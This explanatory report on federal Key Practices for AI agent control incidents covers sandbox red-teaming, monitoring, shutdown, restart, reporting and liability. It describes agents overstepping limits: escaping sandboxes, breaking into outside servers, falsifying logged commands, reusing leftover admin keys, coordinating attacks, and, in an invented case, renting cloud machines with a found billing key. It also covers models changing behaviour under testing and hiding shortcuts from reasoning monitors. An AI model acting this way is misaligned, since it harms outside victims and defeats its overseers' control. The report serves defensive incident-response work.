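Good engineering practice (item 1.10), such as protecting stored data and building security into software from the start, leaves an agent fewer weaknesses to find. But it won't remove them all. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

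Operators can look for such flaws with a red team, a group that plays the attacker with the owner's permission (item 1.9). A red team tests the defenders as well as the barriers. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that CISA's red team got into both of the organizations it tested, so the difference between them showed only in how they responded. The water facility quickly detected and isolated the intrusion, while the government organization failed to act on its security alerts.

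The agencies recommend that operators red-team their controls with both people and AI systems before putting the controls into use. AI can try many more attacks than a human team has time for, and it is likely to come up with the same ones as the agent the controls must contain. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models for this on a large scale. The weaknesses they found included ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Agents had exploited much the same weaknesses in the summer, when OpenAI was not looking for them.

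OpenAI also plans to have models attack its boundaries continuously, which goes further than a test before deployment. This seems wise because engineers keep changing the systems around a sandbox, and any change can introduce a new vulnerability.

AI red-teaming is risky because the AI is itself a capable agent instructed to break through barriers. If it escapes the test, it could cause the kind of incident the test is meant to prevent. The agencies therefore advise using AI for red-teaming only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. For example, an operator might let AI attack a copy of its network that has no connection to the original. However, the controls around critical systems probably need the most thorough testing, and a copy may lack a forgotten setting that affects the original's security. The agencies list AI red-teaming for critical systems as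 future work, so for now people have to do that testing.

Item 1.9 covers only how operators test their controls, so an operator could follow it while leaving all daily monitoring to AI. Johnson reads it more broadly, as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain the models under test.

### Getting people ready

Practice 2 begins with indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses (item 2.1). An indicator is an observable sign, such as a login attempt on a server unrelated to the task. Written indicators are most useful when the person who sees the sign doesn't understand its importance, as happened at OpenAI in June. OpenAI says it is now setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

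Drills (item 2.2) show whether such rules work. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu argues that a completed assessment can't show whether an organization's defenses and response procedures will work together today. Many companies have rehearsed for ransomware or stolen data, but Hengesbaugh finds that few have updated their plans for AI incidents.

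A drill can be simple. In-Q-Tel (2026) has a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. SANS, which trains security professionals, sets a harder test in its readiness checklist, asking whether the organization has rehearsed two or more severe incidents in the same week. Saul wants machine-learning engineers and business owners to take part along with the incident team. A good exercise for a control incident would make them decide whether to stop an expensive training run before they know what the agent is doing, since they may face that choice in a real incident.

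Many companies already have an address for reports of software flaws and could also use it for reports from outsiders affected by an agent (item 2.3). But whoever reads these reports must be able to compare them with the company's current agent runs. OpenAI knew about the breach at Hugging Face for days before connecting it with its own agents.

Organizations that could be breached need a plan too. SANS asks them whether their incident plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their customers. Few plans written before this summer are likely to cover this.

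The agencies also advise developers to work with independent external auditors and evaluators (item 2.4). An auditor checks whether a company does what it claims, and an evaluator tests the models or controls directly. Johnson describes the outsiders' task as assessing a company's controls and its monitoring of agent tests.

Outsiders can do this only if they have enough access. 卜 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines require auditors to have sufficient access to verify the claims in a safety case, the structured argument that a training run is safe enough to start or continue. The guidelines also require another employee to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. This check is useful, but the dissenter still works for the company. The argument may also be weaker than the term "safety case" suggests, because OpenAI treats full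 safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### The price of isolation

A network with no outside connection is the safest place to test an agent, but developers also need to know how it will behave on the live internet, where customers will use it. An offline test can underestimate an agent's abilities because a website it needs is missing. It can also fail to reveal careless behavior because there are no people outside the test for the agent to disturb.

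OpenAI's compromise is to have its most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). An agent can practice searching and reading on the copy, and submitting a form there affects no one. This setup would have kept the false tip from reaching the Philadelphia police. But a stored copy goes out of date, and it is a poor substitute for a live service that has to process a login or a purchase.

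Agents may also notice that the web they are using is artificial, for instance because the news stops on a certain date. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to watch for models that recognize a test and change their behavior in response. If agents behave better when they suspect a test, offline results will be too reassuring. Suspecting a test can also make agents behave worse, as in July, when the agents' mistaken theory about the grader led them to Hugging Face.

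Safeguards involve a similar trade-off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company reduced them in July to allow full testing of cyber risks, but an agent with fewer internal restraints needs stronger barriers around it. Testers can often make a hacking test both realistic and isolated by building a replica of a company network. It is much harder to learn offline how an agent treats real people and their websites. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which probably leaves some questions about that behavior unanswered until access resumes.

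Isolation also takes time and computing power. After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. The company prioritized safety and alignment research in the move, so the new rules had evidently delayed some of that work too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

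Part of this cost came from rebuilding in a hurry, and a developer that designs its systems for isolation from the start should spend less. But monitoring costs money on every run, and small evaluation firms may struggle to afford it. Since the practices are voluntary, a developer that skips them can also save time and money compared with a competitor that follows them, unless one of its agents escapes.

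## Detecting, stopping and restarting agents (practices 3 to 7)

Isolation makes an incident less likely, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested. Once agents are running, practices 3 to 7 call for the operator to watch them, check that the monitors work, save evidence, stop unwanted activity and strengthen containment before restarting them.

In an abstract for the May workshop (NIST, 2026), Saul describes a traditional four-phase cycle in which containment, eradication and recovery form a single phase. NIST, NSA and CISA instead separate shutting down (practice 6) from resuming (practice 7). The separation makes sense for control incidents because resuming work means restarting the agent that caused the trouble, which isn't the case when a shop brings its website back online after a hacker breaks in.

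### Noticing unexpected activity

Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, so operators first need to know what they expect. This is easy for fixed limits. If a task needs three websites, the operator can write a rule before the run starts so that a connection to any other site raises an alert.

Permitted actions that form a strange pattern are harder to spot, such as when an agent opens one customer file after another though its task concerns a single customer. Security teams usually learn what is normal over several weeks and look for departures from it. In training, the model keeps changing, so normal behavior changes too. An agent that rarely used the command line on Monday may use it constantly by Friday because it has learned that this helps. Saul (2026) recommends that companies document in advance how a system can fail, including where a compromise could hide behind "normal"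 behavior.

Johnson reports that the guidance recommends outside monitoring tools to make sure models don't use tools or privileges they shouldn't have. Cybersecurity experts said the companies' test environments lacked such monitoring over the summer.

An alert also has to identify the agent that caused it, which is difficult if many agents share one account. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes one solution for companies that use Microsoft's products. Each managed agent gets its own identity in the company's directory, with named owners, a record of its logins and a risk score. Some of these features require an extra license. A developer that starts thousands of short training runs would probably have to build its own version.

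The amount of data is another difficulty. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in test environments because there is so much data to go through. Even a good monitor can produce too many alerts at this scale. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents in a day and 20 of them do something serious. A monitor that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 218 alerts, about 200 of them false. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one day's alerts will take more than 36 hours of work.

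Operators can reduce this load by sorting alerts by how much harm a mistake would do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. An attempt to create an administrator account could stop the run immediately, since few tasks require one and a false alarm would lose only some work. An unusual series of file searches could wait for human review.

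### Checking and protecting the monitors

Practice 4 is for operators to validate and secure their monitors. When a monitor raises no alerts, the agents may have behaved well or the monitor may have stopped working. An operator can tell which by having each monitor send a regular signal that it is running, and treating a missing signal as an alert.

That only proves that the monitor is on. To find out whether it detects anything, the operator can stage a harmless event, such as a test program contacting a forbidden address, and see whether the alert reaches someone who acts on it. The staff on call shouldn't know about the test in advance, or it will measure only the software. The operator has to repeat these tests when the model changes, because a new model may behave differently.

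To be secure, a monitor should run under separate accounts, on machines that the agents can't control, and the agents should not have permission to edit its logs. This matters because some of the July transcripts contained falsified commands, and investigators had less reason to doubt records from systems the agents had not touched.

AI monitors need further checks. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside the companies. They propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test the claims that its monitors cover every setting in which it uses agents internally, would detect an agent running without authorization, and deserve trust themselves. Apollo Research, the evaluation organization behind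 the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

OpenAI would not have met the first claim before July, because its monitoring of written reasoning concentrated on the coding agents its staff used. But coverage alone would not have been enough on June 27, when an alert reached people and they let the run continue. A complete test of monitoring therefore has to include how staff respond to alerts.

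A recent result gives a reason not to depend on any single kind of monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then took fewer shortcuts that it discussed openly and more that it didn't mention. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

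This case shows that training can make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence. An operator that relies on that reasoning needs to know how the developer trained the model, which a customer or outside tester may be unable to find out. But this was one accidental case involving shortcuts rather than escapes, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would miss a control incident.

Monitors that examine a model's internal activity might help when the model's written output leaves something out. Anthropic has such monitors but said in December 2026 that they are not yet a primary defense. For now, they can add to other evidence, but having one is not a reason for an operator to remove a network control.

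The UK institute also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. The cybersecurity and AI experts whom Johnson cites favor a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems. That seems right, provided that the parts don't all depend on the same record, such as a transcript, because if it were altered they could all make the same mistake.

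### The evidence from an agent run

Under practice 5, operators should collect, retain and analyze evidence. An agent run can leave more evidence than a human intruder would, because the scaffolding can record each action and the text that led to it. But the operator has to start saving these records before the run goes wrong, and each kind of record has gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main limitation |
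|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent tried to do, and in what order | Effects on outside systems may be missing |
| Written reasoning | What the agent appeared to plan or know | It may leave out the real reason for an action |
| Instructions and material the agent read | Whether somebody directed the action | Web pages and shared files change later |
| Network and server logs | Which systems exchanged data, and when | They rarely show why |
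| Model version, settings and safeguards | Which other runs might behave the same way | Developers may delete old versions during training |
| Copy of the machine's disk and memory | Files, programs and passwords left there | It disappears if the operator deletes the machine first |

The last row conflicts with practice 1, because deleting a single-use machine after a run also destroys the evidence on it. An operator can avoid this by having an alert cancel the automatic deletion and save a copy of the machine.

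The third row matters because an action counts as a control incident only if nobody instructed it. If an agent read a web page on Tuesday and the page had changed by Wednesday, investigators may never learn whether the original contained a planted command. Saving everything an agent reads takes a lot of storage, but it is the most direct way to find out.

The saved material may include passwords the agent found or data it took from another company, which anyone who breaks into the evidence store could use. Few people should have access to the store, and the operator should cancel any passwords found there without waiting for the investigation to end.

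#### Why a run may not repeat

In many ordinary programs, an engineer can reproduce a fault by entering the same input again. This often fails with agents. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Even when the software always picks the most likely piece, small rounding differences between calculations on parallel chips can occasionally change which piece is most likely. One different word early on can lead the agent to run a different command, get a different result and then make a different plan.

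These differences accumulate over a long task. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of making the same choice at each of 3,000 steps, it would repeat the whole run exactly about 5% of the time. The agent's surroundings also change. A website may have new content, or another agent may have removed the note that prompted the first agent to act.

If investigators rerun a task and the incident doesn't recur, they haven't shown that it was a fluke. They need the original record to find out what happened, and many reruns from a saved starting point to estimate how often it might happen again. They also need the exact version of the model, because training changes a model slightly even within an hour.

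#### Analyzing the record

The amount of text is a problem for investigators as well as monitors, and Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents that help with the analysis can be unreliable. A sensible precaution is to have people check the passages that support the main conclusions against a second source, such as the gateway's logs.

An AI model provider may also refuse to process a team's evidence during an incident, because attack code in a log can look much like a request for help with an attack. SANS asks companies whether they could switch to computing capacity they control if this happened. An incident team should test its analysis tools on realistic material beforehand.

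How much to keep, and for how long, is still unsettled. In November, two weeks after it posted the Key Practices, NIST listed monitoring and evidence collection among its areas for future work. For now, operators could keep the records at least until they finish any restart review. OpenAI's case suggests keeping them longer, since the first warning signs dated from May, two months before the breach.

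### Stopping a group of agents

Practice 6 is for operators to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. Johnson says the agencies encourage "shut down policies" that govern when a company should take a model or test offline. Operators also need the stopping mechanisms from practice 1, and staff with the authority to use them.

If malware has infected only one office computer, responders can contain it by disconnecting that computer from the network, and then examine the machine. An AI agent is usually spread across several machines, with the model running on one group of servers, the scaffolding on another, and the agent's commands on a third machine. Disconnecting that third machine stops some of the agent's actions, but the model may still be able to act through other tools.

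When agents cooperate, responders may not know which ones belong to the group, and an agent that has done nothing wrong may already have read the others' messages. In July, most agents that had been on the message board for a while joined the attack quickly, so an operator that stopped only those already attacking would soon have had more to stop. It is safer to halt every run that can reach the same shared service, then release those that turn out to be unconnected.

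Halting agents one by one gives the rest time to continue. The operator needs a single command that stops the model from producing output for the whole group and prevents the job scheduler from starting replacements. Many schedulers restart failed jobs automatically, which is useful when a machine breaks down but would replace the agents the operator had just halted.

Even then, some activity may continue, because a program that an agent has already started no longer needs the model, and a stolen password works until someone cancels it. Responders therefore have to freeze the machines, cancel the agents' credentials and prevent changes to shared storage. They can then watch the network for traffic from the group's machines or accounts, since any traffic after the halt points to something they missed. If this work is incomplete, agents can regain access, as OpenAI agents did on July 19 when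 they used keys left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

Shutting everything down can interrupt unrelated work, but shutting down too little may let an incident spread. The decision tree that Saul wants companies to prepare for shutdowns therefore also covers the consequences of doing nothing. These are easy to overlook because people see an interrupted training run immediately but may not learn for days about damage to someone else's server.

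According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the potential risks. This suits a restart or a long pause, but it would be a poor rule for an emergency stop, because the agents would keep running while the engineer on call explained the risks to an executive. Operators can let the engineer stop a run immediately and leave the decision to resume it to executives.

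### What to prove before a restart

Practice 7 asks operators to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity. After OpenAI's restart on July 7, blocking the known routes kept agents off the internet for only a day, which shows why operators need to verify containment as well as strengthen it. Verification means testing whether the agents can find another route.

Investigators should first establish how the incident happened. If they can't explain how an agent got from its sandbox to an outside server, nobody can be sure that a repair closed the right gap. A developer that restarts the agent without an explanation should use an environment that shares no services or credentials with the old one.

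The company also has to establish that the agents left nothing behind. SANS distinguishes between proving that nobody tampered with a company's files and finding no evidence of tampering, which may only reflect a short search or poor logs. To support the stronger claim, a company can compare its systems with a copy that it knows to be good, or rebuild them from that copy. The agencies include such "clean recovery baselines" in their list of preparations, which makes sense because nobody can make a trustworthy copy after agents have had administrator access.

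The developer next tests the same model on a similar task with the same safeguards. The number of runs matters because a small test can easily miss rare events. If 300 independent runs produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, launching 20,000 agents could lead to 200 escapes. This calculation doesn't hold if agents can share what they find, because the runs are then no longer independent. A developer that plans to run agents together should therefore test them together, in a replica where an escape can't hurt anyone.

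The operator should also run the saved record of the incident through the repaired monitors. If they don't flag the original incident, they probably won't catch a variation of it.

All of this concerns containment, the only thing practice 7 mentions by name. A model can pass every test here because the stronger barriers hold, even if it still has the tendency that caused the incident. That may be acceptable after a minor incident. After the July breach, OpenAI took the more cautious course and stopped all training and use of the research model. The people who approve a restart should know whether the model has changed or only the barriers around it.

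The people deciding whether to restart a run will probably be under pressure, since idle computing hardware costs money. It helps to write down the restart conditions before the run begins, when nobody has a deadline to meet.

### An invented incident, from alert to restart

In this invented case, a developer is testing 60 agents on long data-analysis tasks. Each agent has its own virtual machine, but they all share a folder of reference files. The gateway lets them contact one outside cloud company because the tasks use its public datasets.

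At 22:40 on a Tuesday, an agent running a slow calculation finds a billing key in an old settings file. It uses the key to rent a faster machine from the cloud company, then leaves a note in the shared folder explaining how to do it. The network monitor raises no alert because the gateway allows traffic to that company. At 23:15, a monitor that reads tool calls flags a purchase by a second agent.

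The engineer on call finds the note and learns that three agents have rented seven machines. She can't tell whether an attacker planted the note, but the shutdown policy requires a stop after any unauthorized purchase, so she doesn't have to find out first. At 23:22 she halts all 60 agents, because they can all read the folder. The control software pauses their virtual machines without deleting them and stops the scheduler from starting new ones. She cancels the billing key. The rented machines are still running, so she contacts the cloud company, which disconnects them and saves copies of their disks.

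On Wednesday, investigators review everything the first agent had read. They find no planted command, and the folder's history shows that the agent wrote the note itself, so they record a control incident. They then run its task 20 times from a saved starting point, in a replica with a dummy purchasing service. The agent tries to rent a machine in four of them. If they had run the task only once, they would probably not have seen this and might have called the incident a fluke.

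By Friday, engineers have blocked purchases at the gateway, given each agent a separate, read-only copy of the folder, and added a monitoring rule for purchases. When they run Tuesday's records through the monitor, the alert comes within a minute of the first purchase instead of after 35 minutes. In 300 further test runs, the agents try to buy computing power 61 times, and the gateway blocks every attempt. This is better evidence that the block works than 300 runs with no attempts, which would not have tested it. But the red team finds a second billing key in a forgotten script, so the developer postpones the restart.

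Over the weekend, engineers search every shared system for keys and replace the ones they find. On Monday, the responsible executive reads a short summary of the remaining risks, including that the model still tries to spend money without permission. He approves a restart with five agents after the cloud company sets the account's spending limit to zero. The other 55 agents start on Wednesday, once engineers have checked the first two days of logs.

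## Telling those affected, the government and the public (practices 8 to 10)

In the invented incident, the engineer on call contacted the cloud company that night because it could disconnect the machines her agents had rented. Operators will often have to tell outsiders this early, although NIST, NSA and CISA list "Report" as the last of their five stages. The NSA uses the same order in its announcement, which has organizations contain an incident and "then report" it.

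The agencies recommend that an operator coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify the government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). They also want organizations to rehearse reporting in their drills (item 2.2). The Key Practices are voluntary, so they don't require an operator to report an incident, though laws may.

Coordinating is two-way, while notifying is mostly one-way. The Frontier Model Forum drew a similar distinction in its slides for NIST's May workshop. The slides predate the Key Practices by five months, so the last column of this table is only an approximate match.

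| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction | Closest practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Contain and repair the damage | In real time, once someone identifies the incident | Both ways, between internal teams and affected parties | 8 |
| Incident reporting | Keep authorities aware and able to oversee | Afterwards, within a set period | One way, usually from industry to an authority | 9 |
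| Information-sharing | Learn together and prevent incidents | Continuous | Among companies, researchers and governments | 10 |

Under the Forum's scheme, practice 8 is part of the response. An operator that leaves it until after the restart will tell victims too late.

The content of each message depends on what the recipient will do with it. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that governments should start with a report's public purpose, the actions and decisions it is meant to drive, and use that to set the deadline and the questions on the form. Healey is writing about government rules for cyber incidents, but the same test works for messages to victims and researchers.

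### What a victim needs

A victim has to close the intruder's way in and find out what was taken. The operator can help with both because it may have a record of every command its agent ran. Victims of human hackers rarely get such a record.

Suppose an agent under test breaks into a parts supplier's server. The developer's first message to the supplier should give the times of the intrusion, the internet addresses and accounts the agent used, and whether the agent is still running. The developer can list the copied files and anything the agent left behind later, as investigators confirm them. It shouldn't wait until it can explain the break-in before sending the first message, because the supplier can change its passwords without knowing why the agent broke in.

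The two companies also have to agree on what to do with the copied data. If the developer deletes it at once, nobody else can steal it from the developer, but the supplier may never learn exactly what was copied. It is usually better to lock the data away and delete it once the supplier agrees.

An incident may harm others besides the server's owner. In July, the damage also reached Hugging Face's users and a Modal customer. An operator usually can't identify another company's customers, so that company has to tell them. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the software's maker also needs to know, because other users are at risk until the maker issues a fix.

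The developer's first call to a victim may be awkward. *Responding to AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm Skadden, advises companies on what to do when an outside researcher reports a flaw found with AI. It recommends treating the contact as both an incident and a possible legal risk, and first asking whether the researcher is disclosing the flaw in good faith or broke in without permission. With an escaped agent, both are partly true, because the agent broke in and the developer is now reporting it in good faith. The victim's lawyers may therefore limit what its engineers can say, just when engineers on both sides need to compare logs.

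Potential victims can prepare for this call. Simon and colleagues recommend a written vulnerability disclosure policy, which states what testing a company permits, where to send reports and when the finder may publish. A developer that writes to the address in that policy is more likely to reach a security team than one that messages customer support.

### Which agency to tell, and how soon

The heading of practice 9, "Notify Government", does not name an agency. Neither the NSA's announcement nor Johnson's article gives an office to contact or a deadline.

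For a break-in, CISA is the most practical choice of the three, because it already takes voluntary reports from any organization. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a company can file online without signing in. CISA estimates that this takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information, which is realistic for a first notice but not for a full account of what several hundred agents did. A company that signs in can save a draft, track its report and follow up with CISA.

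A developer with a testing agreement could also tell CAISSI, and a defense contractor could tell the NSA. This is only an inference from the agencies' existing roles.

The right deadline depends on what the government intends to do. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give an AI provider at most 24 hours from discovering an incident to notify a government agency, which could then coordinate an emergency containment response. Providers would write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deploying it, and any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if there was no attacker or victim. But an agent might escape early in training, before there was a case to weaken.

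India requires companies to report within six hours, a rule that Healey calls especially onerous. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its members are developers who would have to meet those deadlines, but the warning is reasonable, since the full accounts of the July breach took more than a month.

Reporting in two steps would meet both concerns. Within hours, the operator could tell the government that an agent has escaped, what it can reach and whether anyone has stopped it. A fuller report could follow once investigators have reliable findings. But the early notice is useful only if the agency that receives it can act on it, which requires, for example, staff available at any hour who know whom to call at the cloud provider. The Forum also warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond.

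Companies may also have to report the same event several times. Healey cites a federal count of 22 agencies with cyber reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. The government uses 13 forms and 10 websites. Adapting an existing form for control incidents makes more sense than adding another.

### Whether CISA's form can record an incident without an attacker

CISA announced a new version of its form on November 9, less than a month after NIST posted the Key Practices. According to Mascellino, CISA now asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider threat. It wants organizations to describe what they observed using MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' techniques. This would let its analysts compare reports, link attacks on different organizations and warn other likely targets, which is the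 kind of clear purpose Healey wants a form to have.

The victim of an escaped agent could fill it in fairly easily. Hugging Face could have described the hacking techniques and the stolen credentials without knowing that the intruders were somebody's test agents. If the same agents had broken into five companies, similar reports from each might have helped CISA see that the break-ins had one source.

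Operators will find the form harder to use. When an agent breaks into a server, "hacking techniques" fits well enough, even though no human did the hacking. But none of the four categories suits the agents that rented seven machines in the invented incident. They installed no malware and tricked nobody, and they paid with a billing key from an old settings file. "Insider threat" comes closest, although an analyst will probably picture a disgruntled employee. NIST's invitation to the May workshop described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are both targets and sources of risk, and CISA's categories work better when the systems are targets.

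If one developer's agents broke into 20 companies and the reports were badly categorized, CISA might mistake the break-ins for a criminal campaign and warn whole industries about a criminal group that doesn't exist. It would help if CISA also asked whether an AI agent took the actions and, if so, whether anyone directed it. CISA would need to include an "unknown" option for reports filed in the first hours of an incident.

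Neither Mascellino nor Pogorelec mentions a question on the new form about whether the operator's own agent caused the incident. Until CISA adds one, an operator can say so plainly in an emailed report, which CISA still accepts.

CISA has a program for critical infrastructure information that can protect companies' submissions from disclosure. It is less clear whether a developer's training logs would qualify, so a company should ask before sending them. CISA also wants only the personal information needed to understand the incident. An agent's transcript may contain the names and messages of people whose files it opened, and the operator should remove these before submitting it.

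### What to publish

Other developers need to know whether their own systems could fail in the same way. Shostack + Associates' *Lesson-learning workstream* lists a talk by Adam Shostack and Adrian Sanabria at this year's RSA security conference. They argued that every industry concerned with safety has a process for publishing the details of its accidents, and that cybersecurity is holding itself back by hiding its failures.

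Useful details about a control incident include the task, the safeguards the tester had switched off, what the monitors showed and how the staff responded. The number of runs also matters, because three escapes in 300 runs are far more worrying than three in 3 million.

A company shouldn't publish a working attack on software that nobody has fixed, or name a victim that wants to stay anonymous. Future agents may also read incident reports, as the July agents had read the paper describing their own test. A developer might therefore explain what its monitor missed without publishing exactly what the monitor now looks for.

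But secrecy makes a report less convincing. In a draft essay, Shostack and Tarah Wheeler argue that classified input needlessly damages the credibility of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body set up to review major cyber incidents. A company's report is similarly less credible if the logs behind it are secret. The company can reduce this problem by letting outsiders read the logs and describe in general terms what it has removed, as OpenAI did with the investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

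Developers can also share some unpublished details with each other. The Frontier Model Forum runs channels for sharing information about flaws in models, threats to models and capabilities of concern, such as advanced hacking. A control incident may involve a flaw or a dangerous capability, but the most important lesson may be what the model tends to do when it gets stuck, which none of the Forum's examples covers. The Forum also advises against setting up information sharing in a way that accidentally triggers a duty to report, presumably because companies would then share less.

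### Whether the practices leave victims exposed

Parnes published his criticism on behalf of victims in an opinion piece on December 3. He co-founded Mitiga, which sells threat detection and incident response for cloud systems. He therefore has a commercial interest in making organizations worry about becoming victims, though his criticism could still be right.

Because of item 2.3 and practice 8, a victim that knows whose agent broke in should have someone to contact. It can use ordinary incident response guidance, such as SP 800-61r3, for its own repairs.

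But both measures depend on the operator. Practice 8 can't help until the operator notices the incident, and until then the victim may not know whose reporting channel to use. If the operator ignores the practices altogether, the victim may have no channel. Parnes's criticism is therefore fair for the first days of an incident, when the victim has the most to lose by waiting.

CISA could help close this gap. When a victim reports an intrusion by an unknown party, the agency could send the intruder's internet addresses and account names to AI developers and testing firms and ask them to search their network logs. The victim then wouldn't have to guess whom to ask for help. Such a request on July 13 might have led OpenAI to its agents several days sooner. This wouldn't always work, because agents can send their traffic through other people's systems, and the addresses would then point to another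 victim. CISA would also need an up-to-date list of contacts at each developer.

### Reasons for silence, and the case for reporting near-misses

Companies may keep quiet because they fear lawsuits. According to Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere*, people will come to see cyber incidents by AI agents as foreseeable, and will expect companies that use advanced agents to have reasonable protections. A near-miss report is dated proof that a company knew about a weakness. If an agent later escapes by the same route, the victim's lawyers will ask why the company hadn't fixed it. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody write the near-miss down. This would be bad for safety, and it might not protect the company for long, since alerts and staff messages could also show that it knew.

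Security is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but not to keep an incident from the victim. Companies' concern for their reputation is harder to address, because one that monitors carefully can find more incidents to disclose and so look worse than its rivals. But silence can also hurt a company's reputation, as when the Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic for its delay.

Near-miss reports are most valuable when several developers rely on similar systems. Suppose ten developers use the same software to fetch packages, and one discovers that its agents could leave messages there. If it tells the other nine, they can fix the flaw before an agent uses it. If OpenAI had sent such a report in June, other developers could have checked their own package services weeks before the public heard about the breach.

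Reporting every event separately would not be practical. At CISA's estimate of 30 minutes each, 1,000 reports would take 500 hours to file, plus the time to read them. Incidents that affect outsiders need to be reported individually and promptly. Most near-misses don't require action the same day, so a developer could summarize them every few months, by type and with the number of runs.

Confidentiality can make such reports less risky for the people who file them. In the United States, for example, pilots can report near-misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the reports. Removing names would protect AI developers less, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and readers could often guess which one a report describes. A joint summary from several developers would hide each company better, but researchers would find it harder to connect a failure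 with a particular model.

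## What voluntary practices change in law

A developer that ignores all ten Key Practices breaks no law by doing so and faces no penalty from NIST, NSA or CISA. But others can give a voluntary document legal weight, as happened with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST published the first version in 2014 as optional advice, mainly for critical infrastructure, and in 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use the framework.

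### Reasonable care in a negligence case

If an agent escapes from a test and wipes a small company's order records, the company could sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the damage. The Key Practices are mainly relevant to how much care was reasonable. The company's lawyer could ask why the agent had an open internet connection when three federal agencies had recommended an allowlist. A developer that had used an allowlist could cite the same advice in its defense.

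US courts generally let a jury weigh such guidance as evidence. Departing from voluntary guidance isn't enough by itself to prove carelessness, as breaking a safety statute can be. Following the guidance doesn't guarantee a successful defense, and neither does following common industry practice. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that defends an insecure sandbox by showing that its rivals' were no better might lose for the same reason.

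The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the resulting loss. Suppose it would cost $400,000 to stop agents from sharing a package service, and sharing it carries a 2% chance of an escape that does $50 million in damage. The expected loss is $1 million, so leaving the service shared looks careless. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $250,000 and the same decision looks reasonable.

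Courts rarely have numbers like these, and nobody can supply a good value of P for agents. The agencies' advice to expect agents to exploit weaknesses "frequently" (item 1.8) partly makes up for this. The advice isn't a measurement, but after October 16 an operator will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an agent looking for a way out. The California legislature has similarly linked care to foresight. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), quotes the legislature's view that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That sentence gives nobody a right to damages, though a court could take it into account.

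The guidance is weaker evidence on other points. The agencies describe the methods as still emerging, so a developer can argue that reasonable companies hadn't settled on them yet. Many courts also refuse compensation in negligence cases for purely financial loss without injury or property damage. A victim whose only expense was paying investigators after a break-in could lose the case even if the developer had been careless.

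### What lawyers advise

Hengesbaugh, who wants companies to add AI incidents to their existing response plans, recommends a different resource, the AI Incident Response Framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. A court may therefore hear about several versions of good practice. Law360 warns about rising expectations, and the Skadden lawyers give advice on a victim's first contact with whoever found the flaw. Both are more about legal exposure than about which framework to follow.

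Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warns that any candid incident report could help a plaintiff, not just a near-miss report. The Key Practices add to these records, since the agencies recommend tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports.

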